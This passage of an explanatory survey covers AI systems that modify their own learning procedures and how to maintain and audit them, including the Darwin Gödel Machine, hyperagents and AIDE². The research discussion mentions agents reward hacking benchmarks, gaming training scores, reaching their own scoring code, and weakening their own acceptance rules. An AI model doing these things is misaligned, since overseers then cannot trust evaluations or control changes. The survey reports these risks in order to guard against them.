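# Debugging, maintaining and auditing AI systems that change their own learning procedures

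## How a system changes its own learning procedure

A machine learning system follows a procedure to turn experience into changed behaviour. In most systems, people write that procedure and the system never changes it, but some systems do. Researchers have studied these systems under several names, including meta-learning (learning to learn), self-referential learning and recursive self-improvement. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dates the first concrete algorithms to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an evolutionary search over learning procedures as well as solutions. In 1991, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote the rule for adjusting a neural network's connections as a formula with its own adjustable parameters. Large language models, which can read and write program code, have since made such systems much easier to build.

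When an engineer corrects a fault in a system that changes its own learning procedure, another part of the system may overwrite the correction the next day. This makes the system harder to maintain than ordinary software, where corrections to the code stay in place.

### Levels of change

The *learning procedure* is the rule or program a system uses to turn experience into changed behaviour. It may be an optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors), a loss function (the formula that scores those errors) or a complete training script. The *improvement mechanism* is the part of a system that proposes and applies changes to the learning procedure, or to an agent as a whole. A *level* is a position in a chain where each part changes the one below it. Level 0 is what the system has learned, level 1 is the learning procedure, and level 2 is whatever changes the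 learning procedure.

A simple spam filter might store a number for every word, add up the numbers for the words in a message and block the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The stored numbers are level 0. When a user reports a mistake, the filter changes the number for each word in that message by a step of 0.1, upward if it missed spam and downward if it blocked a legitimate message. This rule is level 1. Once a week, another program might replay last month's mail with steps of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and install the step that produced the fewest mistakes. That program is level 2, the highest level in this system because nothing in the system changes it.

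Now the filter begins to block invoices. The cause may be a bad number for the word "payment", a step so large that one report wipes out months of learning, or a replay month that contained no invoices. Correcting the number for "payment" fixes only a fault at level 0. If the step or the replay caused the problem, the filter will soon learn the bad number again.

Many systems called "self-improving" change only level 0. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes testing whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robotics, uses nearly the same criterion and counts an update as recursive when it changes the reward code, the task generators, the training pipeline or the verifiers. *Harness-S* (2026) describes a system whose updates are not recursive in this sense. It trains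 a language model on successful behaviour from several alternative harnesses. A *harness* is the code around a language model that gives it tools, memory, control flow and tests. The model's weights change repeatedly, but the optimiser, the verifier and the pool of harnesses stay as people set them.

### Opacity and maintainability

*Opacity* is the degree to which people cannot tell what a system does, or why, from its code, weights and records. *Maintainability* is how easily and safely people can find and repair faults in a system and make other changes to it. Opaque systems are often hard to maintain, but not always. A team that cannot interpret a neural network may still maintain it well if they keep every earlier version and have tests they trust. Conversely, a program made of plain rules can be easy to read but very risky to change, because each rule depends on many others.

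Self-modification may make an AI system more opaque. When people write the learning procedure, an investigator who cannot interpret the weights can still read the rule that produced them. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) points out that this advantage shrinks once the rule is itself learned, and that learning becomes harder to interpret and to monitor for biases picked up from data. How much harder depends on where the rule is stored.

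### A learning rule in network weights

A conventional neural network has weights, the numbers on its connections, and a fixed algorithm that adjusts them. This algorithm is usually gradient descent, which moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (Schmidhuber, 1993) gave a construction to show that a network could, in principle, run and improve its own weight-changing algorithm.

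Every connection in this network has a binary address. Special input units feed the network its own errors. One group of output units emits the address of a connection that the network is to read, and a further input unit then delivers that connection's current weight. Another group, mod, emits the address of a connection to change, and one more output, Δ, gives the size of the change. At each time step every weight follows the rule

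wᵢⱼ(t+1) = wᵢⱼ(t) + Δ(t) · g(‖adr(wᵢⱼ) − mod(t)‖²)

where adr(wᵢⱼ) is the connection's address and g is a function that is close to 1 when the two addresses match and close to 0 otherwise. In effect the network picks out one weight and changes it. With a thousand connections, an address takes ten bits. The connections that drive the address outputs have addresses too, so the network can alter the weights that govern how it alters weights. Levels 1, 2 and above all lie inside one table of numbers.

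The network still cannot modify the ordinary gradient descent that sets its weights at the start of each training sequence. Schmidhuber called the work a thought experiment and named two drawbacks: the algorithm needs a great deal of computation at every time step, and the error surface has many local minima.

Nearly thirty years later Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, made the idea practical by dropping the one-at-a-time addresses. Their weight matrix W receives an input and produces four things: an answer y, a "key" vector k, a "query" vector q and a learning rate β. The layer then feeds the key and the query back through the same matrix, which gives v̄ (the matrix's current response to the key) and v (its response to the query), and updates itself:

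Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + σ(βₜ)(vₜ − v̄ₜ) ⊗ φ(kₜ)

Here σ maps the learning rate to a value between 0 and 1, φ normalises the key, and ⊗ multiplies two vectors into a matrix. The update moves the matrix's output for the key closer to its previous output for the query. The rows of W that produce y hold what the network has learned, the rows that produce k, q and β hold the rule for changing W, and the update rewrites both. Gradient descent trains only the starting matrix W₀. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) later used the same layer to learn procedures for learning tasks one after another. It describes W₀ as encoding a seed self-modification algorithm.

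The self-referential matrix can be compared with DeltaNet, a similar network in which the weights that generate the changes stay fixed after training. The matrix did slightly worse at classifying photographs from five examples per class (61.4% against 62.7%). When the stream of images switched without warning from handwritten characters to photographs, it did better on the photographs (53.3% against 50.4%). On unseen levels of six video games, its normalised score was 20.0, against 18.6 for DeltaNet and 15.3 for a copy with self-modification switched off. Weights that change during use clearly helped in the games, but letting the network also change how it changes them added a gain smaller than the spread between runs.

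In the games, the learning rates β stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, and Irie and colleagues found it hard to infer anything more from them.

A *learned optimiser* is a trained network that computes the weight updates for another network, so its weights are level 1 and the process that trains it is level 2. In 2021 Luke Metz and colleagues used a learned optimiser in its own training. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) uses language-model agents at level 2 to evolve learned optimisers.

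### An agent that rewrites its own code

A harness is a program that turns a language model into an agent by letting it run commands, open files and check results. An agent that can write programs can therefore edit its own harness. The best-known system of this type is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It is named after the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite helps. The Darwin version relies on test results instead of proof.

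The system begins with a single agent, whose harness has one tool for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The agent edits itself with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Each cycle starts when an outer program chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of selection rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. The parent analyses the logs of its own test tasks, which leads to a proposal for one new feature, such as a tool that replaces a single string instead of overwriting the whole file. The system gives the proposal to the parent as an ordinary programming task, and the parent carries it out on its own code, creating a child agent.

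The system then tests the child in stages. The child first attempts ten tasks to check that it can still edit code, and if it can, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, a child that solves over 40% of these and ranks among the archive's top two goes on to 200. The system archives every child that compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent, and discards the rest. Sakana AI, which built the system with a laboratory at the University of British Columbia, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that some low-scoring ancestors supplied features that their descendants used to make large gains.

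Eighty cycles took about two weeks and raised the SWE-bench score from 20% to 50%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included finer file editing, several attempts at each task, and a step that picks the best attempt.

In this design, the same code operates at several levels. When the agent solves a test task, its code is level 0, which experience has improved. When the agent edits itself, the same code is level 1, because it now turns test logs into changed behaviour. A better editing tool therefore improves both levels, and the agent can use the improved tool the next time it changes that tool. Zhang and colleagues state that this design assumes skill at coding benchmarks carries over to skill at self-modification. They also warn that repeated self-modification could produce internal logic too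 complex for people to interpret.

Much of the system stays fixed, including the language model's weights, the benchmarks, the rule for choosing parents and the upkeep of the archive. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, identifies another fixed part that is easy to miss in the original description. The step that turns test logs into an instruction for the next edit was handcrafted, and the agent could not modify it.

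*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) used a simpler outer rule, under which the best agent so far always makes the next edit. People defined "best" by a formula that gives half the weight to test scores and a quarter each to cost and speed. Over 15 iterations, which cost about 7,000 dollars in total, the agent's score rose from 17% to 53% on a sample of 50 SWE-bench tasks. The sample is small and progress was uneven, with a score of 27% one iteration before the 53%. On mathematics and science questions, editing the code around the frozen model brought little improvement, since the main agent often just passed the problem to a reasoning model that was already good at it.

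### An agent that edits a training script

Neither of these coding agents changes how a neural network learns. To do that, an agent has to work on training code. Autoresearch, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, made this approach popular. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the project's core as a script of about 630 lines that trains a language model on a single graphics processor, and reports that agents ran hundreds of experiments on this script with nobody watching.

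*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent edits a training script, trains a model for about five minutes, and checks the model's error on text that was not used in training. If the error fell, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it restores the previous script. The agent can change anything in the script, including the network's architecture and the optimiser. It cannot change the file that prepares the data and computes the error, and a person writes its instructions.

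This system is easier to think about than the Darwin Gödel Machine because its levels are in separate places. Level 0 is the trained model's weights, level 1 is the script, and level 2 is the agent, its instructions and the rule for keeping or restoring. Success at level 1 does not feed back into level 2, so the agent is unchanged even after several hundred rounds of improving the script.

Larger systems also keep evaluation separate from the agents that make changes. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents with different specialities edit architectures, data, losses and schedules, while a separate evaluator (the tests and code used to score each version) makes every measurement. The loop improved all three training recipes it started from. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of agents shares one record of jobs, results and notes,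 while services that run independently of the agents handle training and evaluation.

*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) reports a case in which the boundary moved. During the automated training of a model with 30 billion parameters, the loop detected that measurements for the model's weakest subject were no longer informative, and it changed what its worker agents were to maximise. The loop thus changed level 2 from within, but only once, in a campaign that nobody has repeated.

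### The regress problem

The highest level that people have fixed limits what the levels beneath it can achieve. The weekly program in the spam filter can find the best of three step sizes, but it can never produce the separate rule that rare words need. In one Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the researchers kept the original agent as the editor throughout, so it improved other agents but never itself. Scores rose early and then levelled off.

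Adding a level to improve the fixed one leaves the new level fixed. Some of the researchers behind the modern weight matrix had already built such a network, the DeltaDelta Net, in which a further network generates the weights that DeltaNet keeps fixed. That further network has fixed weights too, and Irie and colleagues observe that such a hierarchy "has no end". *Hyperagents* makes the same point about agents, where placing a meta-meta system above the meta system only moves the limit up a level. Kirsch and Schmidhuber point out that researchers who automate the search for learning algorithms must then design the search algorithm.

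The proposed alternative to a stack of levels is self-reference, in which the designer builds a single program or weight matrix that can change every part of itself, including the part that makes the changes. The weight matrices of 1993 and 2022 do this for weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine does it for much of an agent's code, and hyperagents go further by placing the whole editing procedure inside the editable program.

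The benefit of self-reference is less clear. Kirsch and Schmidhuber showed that it adds no expressive power on its own. A large enough ordinary network with a memory can store a copy of the self-referential network's weights in that memory, update the copy at each step and reproduce every output. As long as gradient descent sets the starting values, both kinds of network also depend equally on a rule that people wrote.

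Kirsch and Schmidhuber removed gradient descent. Their networks began with random weights, modified themselves, and received more running time the better they performed. In a game with two levers, one of which always pays, a good network appeared after about 40 self-modifications, which was no faster than adding random noise to the weights and keeping the best result. In a harder task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying networks improved faster than the noise did, which suggests that selection had also favoured better ways of self-modifying. These are toy problems, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their rule for sharing out running time is itself a small meta-optimiser. If it is, their method shortens the regress of optimisers that need other optimisers, but does not end it.

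Every system described so far keeps some part of itself fixed. Hyperagents ran with frozen language models, a fixed evaluation and, in the main experiments, a fixed rule for choosing parents. These fixed parts limit how well the system can perform, but they are useful to a maintainer because they are the only parts that will work the same way next month as they do today.

### Practice in late 2026

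Most current systems change a harness and leave the model unchanged. In October 2026, *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues) catalogued 107 self-improvement methods and recorded what each one modifies. Only 18 are marked as changing model parameters. The other 89 change harness code, prompts, memory, stored skills or similar material outside the model. One of the 18, ExpGraph, learns how to retrieve past experience while the model that does the tasks stays frozen.

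A system can update its weights without changing its learning procedure. R-Zero trains two copies of a model against each other. One writes questions at the edge of the other's ability, and the other learns from the answers it gives most often. The training algorithm stays the same as the questions adapt. SEAL comes closer to changing the procedure, because its model writes its own training data and directions for the update, and earns a reward when the updated model performs better. EvoTrainer revises the training recipe itself and the code that diagnoses problems, and a person confirms each version before it goes forward.

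The top-level mechanism that makes the changes is usually fixed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* finds that in most search-based systems the rules for proposing, selecting and evaluating changes stay nearly fixed, and classes these systems as precursors of recursive self-improvement. Some harness systems are exceptions. MetaSkill-Evolve updates its task skills quickly and the skill that controls the updating more slowly, while AIDE² rewrites the code of an agent that does AI research.

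Whether a system changes its harness or its weights affects how easily people can repair it. Ren and colleagues describe harness changes as faster and easier to reverse, and weight changes as slower but more lasting across tasks. A harness edit is a piece of text that a reviewer can read and delete. A weight update may change billions of numbers at once. A team can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but it has no simple way to remove one unwanted behavior and keep the rest of what the system learned. When a system edits its training script, a reviewer can read the few lines that changed, but their effects are in the weights.

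## Choosing how complex the improvement mechanism should be

The builder of a self-improving system has to decide how many of its levels may change and how elaborate its search for changes should be. The autoresearch loop is simple in both respects, because a fixed agent edits a single script by trial and error. At the other extreme, a system can keep an archive of past versions, use a formula to choose which ones to modify, store notes between rounds, and rewrite the code that makes its changes.

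A team can decide how many levels to open separately from how to search them. It can open a single level and search it with a complicated method, or open several levels and search them by trial and error. Both kinds of complexity make maintenance harder. Each open level adds a place where a fault can start and leaves fewer parts constant while an investigator looks for it. A more complicated search adds code and settings that somebody has to understand before changing anything. A complex mechanism is therefore worth having only if it finds improvements that a simpler one would miss, or finds improvements with much less human work.

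### Making the modifier editable

The best experimental evidence for making another level editable comes from *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which edits the program. The meta agent's own code is part of that program, so it can rewrite itself as well as the task agent. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the first task agent only passed each problem to a language model in one call and returned the reply. The first meta agent had only a shell, a file editor, the results of earlier tests and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

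The meta agent may change prompts, tools, memory, logging, error handling, and the number and order of model calls. It cannot change the language model, the evaluator, the rule for choosing parents, the task data or the number of iterations. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed so that agents could not game their own evaluation and runs would stay comparable.

In coding, the extra freedom brought no advantage. Over 80 iterations, hyperagents raised their score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%, below the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%, though that system had started from a higher score. That system's instructions were written for coding, so the comparison on other tasks is more interesting. In one task, the agent predicts whether a machine learning conference accepted a paper. In another, it writes the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The agents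 practised on rewards for walking, and in the final test they had to write a reward that would make the robot raise its torso as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, original instructions | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
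| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

Hyperagents clearly outperformed the original Darwin Gödel Machine, whose instructions were still written for improving a coding agent. Compared with the hand-adapted version, which is a fairer test, Hyperagents had the higher median on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. On this evidence, letting the system change its own improvement mechanism saved people the work of adapting the instructions to each new field, but it is unclear whether it also produced better agents.

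The two ablations (runs with one component removed) support both the editable meta agent and the archive, though each has a weakness. On paper review, the starting agent returned its answers in a format that the evaluator could not read, so the scores of 0.0 do not show that the language model could not judge papers, and some of the gain came from learning the format. In the version without an archive, every new agent replaced its parent even if it scored worse. A rule that keeps the best agent so far, like the one in Robeyns and colleagues' coding agent, would avoid that problem and is much simpler than an archive, but the experiment did not include one.

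Zhang and colleagues also tested which part of a hyperagent accounts for its benefit. They took hyperagents that had trained on tasks involving papers and robots and moved them to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They froze the meta agent and gave it 50 iterations to produce better task agents. Their measure, improvement@50, is the gain in test score from the first task agent to the best one, which they chose on separate validation problems. Moving the whole hyperagent gave a gain of 0.630. Moving only the meta agent gave 0.620, moving only the task agent gave 0.100, and moving neither gave 0.0, so nearly all of the transferable skill was in the meta agent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also gained 0.0 when moved to the new task.

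The size of the gain needs careful interpretation, because the original task agent again scored zero due to a formatting failure. A meta agent that had already dealt with such failures would have a large head start. In a longer comparison, hyperagents ran for 200 iterations with self-modification switched on. Those that started with transferred agents reached 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that started from scratch, a difference well within the noise. The meta agent's earlier experience seems to have saved time more than it raised the final score.

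The meta agents had added some recognisable tools to themselves, including a class that records every generation's score and computes whether recent scores are rising, and a memory file of conclusions and plans. One entry in the file recorded that generation 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that a later version should combine the two. A maintainer can read such notes, but they also influence later edits, so explaining an edit requires recovering the memory file as it stood at the time, as well as the code.

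Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown accelerating improvement, since so much of the system stayed fixed. They also point out that agents can still game the training score even when the test tasks are hidden to prevent them from copying the answers. They warn that such systems could evolve faster than people can audit them.

### Starting with a good fixed improver

A second system started with a much better improver. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which Weco AI built to improve agents that do machine learning research. Its inner loop is a research agent that repeatedly edits code, such as a training script, to raise a score. Its outer loop is another agent that rewrites the research agent's code. In the terms used here, the script is level 0, the research agent level 1 and the outer agent level 2.

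The system tests each rewritten research agent on a set of tasks with a fixed dollar budget, so that an agent cannot win by spending more. The agent sees a public score while it works, but the outer loop grades it by averaging its private scores on data it never sees. The system replaces the *incumbent*, the version now in use, with a *candidate*, a changed version proposed as its replacement, if the candidate's grade is higher.

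The outer agent, which did not change during the main run, was a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, running on Claude Opus 4.7. Over eight days it proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two more complete runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

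The final agent then matched or beat the human-built one on four outside benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation puzzles from programming contests, it scored 1,790 to the human-built agent's 1,511, although the starting agent had also narrowly beaten the human-built one. On FML-Bench, which uses research codebases, the scores were nearly equal, at 19.9% and 19.6%. The agent from step 47, before the last two accepted rewrites, did about as well as the final agent on every benchmark except ALE-Bench, so only that benchmark gives a clear reason to keep those rewrites.

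The agents also did less reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving the result it is meant to measure. Srikanth and colleagues asked them to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and placed the kernels in training loops for real models. They counted a kernel as a hack if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed or lost over half of that gain in the training loop. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% at step 47 and 32% for the final agent, against 39% for the human-built one. The outer loop had never optimised for less reward hacking. The test covered only 38 combinations of kernel and model, so the difference between 39% and 32% amounts to about three of them.

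Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether opening level 2 would help. They promoted the agent from step 47 to the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent. Each controlled three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. Final grades averaged 0.780 for the promoted agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The promoted agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs.

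The quality of the fixed improver may explain why this result differs from the hyperagent ablation, in which a fixed meta agent achieved very little. That meta agent had only two tools and a one-line instruction, while the fixed improver in AIDE² was a commercial product. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine fits this explanation, since its fixed instructions performed about as well as a meta agent that could rewrite itself. Letting a system rewrite its improver appears to help most when people have written a poor one, or one for a different task. A team that can write a good improver may get similar results while keeping level 2 fixed, which leaves an investigator one fewer level to check.

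AIDE² also shows that a loop that writes its own search procedure can make it more complex. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent chooses among five strategies with a bandit algorithm, which balances options that have done well against options it has rarely tried. Every five steps, it also takes the best solution so far and continues it under a different strategy. But one of the more useful changes shortened the prompts by replacing the full history in each with a short summary. On two benchmarks, this cut prompts to about a fiftieth of their former length.

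Another accepted change penalised solutions whose scores were far from the median of the leading group, to avoid choosing a lucky result. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on past runs, it left the ranking as it was and never changed which solution the agent chose. They say it is unclear which parts of the final agent improve its performance and which are unused leftovers from earlier steps. The agent also contains a patch to one task's scoring script, which used to fail every test case whenever a single case crashed. The patch was a repair, but it means that the agent's code could reach the code that scored it.

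### What simple search can do

Many of the outer agent's rejected ideas were standard search methods. Separate populations that exchange members lowered the grade by 0.021, and tournaments judged by a language model lowered it by 0.090. Such methods are common in *code evolution*, where a language model writes new versions of a program and an evaluator scores them. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether elaborate versions of this approach beat very simple ones.

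The simplest baseline, independent random sampling, asks a language model for a program many times with the same prompt and keeps the best result. The second baseline, sequential conditioned sampling, generates programs in batches. After each batch, it randomly selects programs that ran without errors, regardless of how well they performed, and shows them to the model as examples for the next batch. After a few batches, the process can restart from scratch. The first method has no settings of its own and the second has three, and each fits in one Python file.

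Gideoni and colleagues compared two simple baselines, random sampling and sequential sampling, with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that has dozens of settings and selects parent programs for quality and diversity. They used nine mathematical problems from the published work on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. Each problem requires a program that constructs an object, such as an arrangement of circles in a square, that improves a known bound. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they could test many programs at once.

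The results were similar elsewhere. On ten optimisation puzzles from ALE-Bench, each baseline beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, the ancestor of AIDE², on six, but random sampling did so on only two. On some tasks, it evidently helps if a method can build on its earlier attempts, but further complexity does not necessarily help.

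Agent design, the task closest to self-improvement, gave the most worrying result. The search methods designed programs that make several calls to a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They chose designs using the 2024 questions, and Gideoni and colleagues tested these on the 2025 questions. ShinkaEvolve, random sampling and ADAS (an earlier system that designs agents) all produced designs that did worse than a majority vote, which requires no search. It asks the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer.

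The search methods had mostly picked lucky designs. They had measured each one only three times on a small set of questions, and the highest of 50 or more noisy scores is likely to be too high. When the researchers measured the winning designs ten times, random sampling's apparent lead over ShinkaEvolve disappeared, and a run of ShinkaEvolve's design had a 0.49 chance of beating a run of random sampling's design. Measuring the most promising designs again before choosing one let random sampling find a design about as good as a ten-way vote, without any change to the search.

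A better prompt can also make a system look as if it has a better search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem contains expert advice, including the best known result and suggestions about where to place large circles. The system reached its published bound in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that just described the problem.

On one of the nine problems, changing the formulation improved the result roughly twenty times as much as searching under the old formulation had. The task was to lower a bound in an "uncertainty inequality". The best bound had been 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all lowered it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions more easily. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3482,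 so the choice among these search methods made no difference.

This finding can support arguments for or against complexity. It suggests that elaborate search adds little, since simple methods reach the same ceiling. It also suggests that systems would improve more if they could change the parts that people now keep fixed, and Gideoni and colleagues name such open-endedness as a promising direction for research. But reformulating a problem means changing the program that checks the answers. In mathematics, people can prove that a new formulation still gives a valid bound, but there is no such proof when a coding agent redefines success on its own tests. A cautious team could let the system suggest new formulations and have people decide whether to adopt them.

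The study ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, and it tested no system that rewrites its own improvement mechanism. On one problem, finding the largest set of vectors with a certain property, AlphaEvolve found a set of 593, while the baselines found 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help, so this result does not show whether its search was better. It does mean that methods that tie on a budget of 20 dollars may not tie on a larger one. However, Gideoni and colleagues mention later work on formal proofs in which a very simple method stayed competitive at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

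### A mathematical limit on self-modification

A theoretical argument also supports restricting what a system may change. An agent that selects changes using a limited number of tests can keep improving its test results while losing the ability to learn anything reliable from them. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this the utility-learning tension. Utility is whatever the agent uses to judge changes, and the agent can have good reason to accept one that raises utility now but makes later learning harder.

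Their result depends on *capacity*, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. They mostly use the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Suppose a spam filter gives every message a fixed score and can only move the threshold for blocking. It can block or pass any single message, but it can never block one message and pass another with a higher score, so its VC dimension is 1.

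If a family has low capacity, then for any desired accuracy and confidence, a certain number of training examples is enough, whatever the data look like. This guarantee is called *distribution-free PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability*. Ordinary theory assumes that the family stays the same during learning, but a self-modifying system can change it, for example by adding layers to a network.

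Wang and colleagues therefore combine every predictor that the system could ever reach through changes it would accept. If H₁, H₂ and so on are the reachable families, the combined family is

G = H₁ ∪ H₂ ∪ H₃ ∪ …

By the theorem, the guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the VC dimension of G is at most some finite number K. Limiting each family separately is not enough. A family with only one predictor has a VC dimension of 0, but a system that can move between all such families can reach every predictor, and the union of these families has unbounded VC dimension.

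To see why a limit is sufficient, let R(h) be the true error rate of a predictor h and R̂(h) its error rate on m training examples. A standard result says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in G satisfies

|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ c · √((K + log(1/δ)) / m)

where c is a constant. Measured errors are then close to true errors for the whole family at once, including any predictor that the system might later move to. If the learner picks the predictor with the lowest measured error, its true error exceeds the best possible in G by at most twice the right-hand side. More examples make this gap as small as anyone likes.

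Suppose there is no limit to how many points G can label in every possible way. Then for any number of examples m, there is a set of 2m points that G can label in every possible way. If each point's label is chosen by tossing a coin, a learner with m examples sees at most half of the points and can only guess the rest, so on average it gets at least a quarter of all the points wrong. Yet G contains a predictor that gets them all right. Since this holds for every m, no number of examples is enough to guarantee that the learner does nearly as well as the best predictor in G.

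A system's capacity can grow without limit through steps that look harmless. Wang and colleagues give the example of a learner that separates two classes with a polynomial and may raise its degree by one whenever this increases utility. A higher degree can always fit the current data at least as well, but each increase also raises the capacity by one, so capacity can grow forever if the degree has no cap. Their proof that an agent will actually do this also assumes that utility directly rewards extra capacity. Without such a reward, the theorem shows that unlimited growth would destroy the guarantee, but not that the growth will happen.

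The analysis helps separate changes to the learning procedure that need a cap from those that do not. Switching optimisers or changing the learning rate does not change the family of predictors, so the finite limit still holds as long as the learner still finds the best fit in the family. Adding layers, experts or stored documents can enlarge the family. Wang and colleagues also give a separate bound for learners that take gradient steps without finding the best fit. It limits overfitting by capping the sum of all the step sizes, but it applies only if the step sizes do not depend on the training examples. This excludes a system that adjusts its own steps based on its training results.

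They turn the theorem into a rule with two gates. Before looking at the validation data, the designer fixes a large family with capacity at most K. A candidate must then pass both of these conditions:

- **Validation:** R̂ᵥ(new) ≤ R̂ᵥ(old) − (2ε + τ)
- **Capacity:** every predictor that the changed system could choose lies inside the fixed family.

R̂ᵥ is the error on the validation data, τ is the smallest improvement worth having, and ε is the most that the validation error is likely to differ from the true error for any predictor in the family. In the worst case, the new version's true error is ε higher than its validation error, and the old version's is ε lower. The requirement of 2ε covers both differences, so each accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ. This also limits the number of changes. If the true error starts at 30%, the lowest possible in the family is 10% and τ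 is 2 percentage points, the rule can accept at most ten changes.

In practice, the validation gate can be far too strict. The value of ε is roughly √((K + log(1/δ)) / n), where K is the capacity limit, 1 − δ is the confidence level and n is the number of validation examples. Wang and colleagues ran a small simulation with a capacity limit of 31, 60 validation examples and 95% confidence, which makes the square root about 0.75. The gate would then require the error rate to fall by twice that, or 150 percentage points, which is impossible. The simulation avoided this by multiplying the bound by a constant of 0.10, but the theorem guarantees only that some constant works, not that 0.10 is large enough. With a constant of 1, reducing ε to one percentage point would take about 340,000 validation examples.

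An agent that edits its own harness can easily satisfy the basic theorem, but the resulting guarantee is of little practical use. If the harness can never exceed 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits, the number of possible harnesses is finite and the VC dimension is at most about 800,000. The frozen language model doesn't increase this bound, because every version calls the same one. A limit on file size therefore preserves the guarantee in principle, but the gate would need about 320 million test tasks to bring ε down to five percentage points. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its best child agents on 200 tasks.

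Large neural networks raise a similar problem. Their capacity often exceeds the number of examples they train on, yet they work well on new data. Wang and colleagues accept this and attribute it to helpful features of the data and the training process, which a worst-case theorem leaves out. They reply that a fixed network may continue to benefit from these features, but a system that keeps changing itself has no guarantee that they will last. This is a reason for caution, but a designer cannot use it to decide how large a particular network should be.

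The proofs change one part of the system at a time and assume that all examples come independently from one unchanging source. Hyperagents change prompts, tools and memory together, and each agent's results influence the next edit. Wang and colleagues say such a system needs a cap on everything it can reach through all its changes combined, and they call calculating this cap the main open problem.

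The gates must also be protected from the system itself. An agent that can edit its acceptance rule (the condition that a candidate must meet) can weaken it to accept a change it would otherwise have to reject. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule immutable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every edit to the rule to preserve the same limit. The last option leads back to the regress problem, since something has to check those edits, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to solve it.

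*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same theorem to human correction. It treats safety training and other corrections as examples for the agent to learn from, and concludes that an agent whose capacity grows without limit may stop generalising from them. The theorem rules out only a worst-case guarantee of generalisation, so a particular system may still learn from corrections. A maintainer can check by correcting the same kind of fault in early and late versions of the system and measuring whether the correction carries over to new cases.

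### Testing whether a component earns its place

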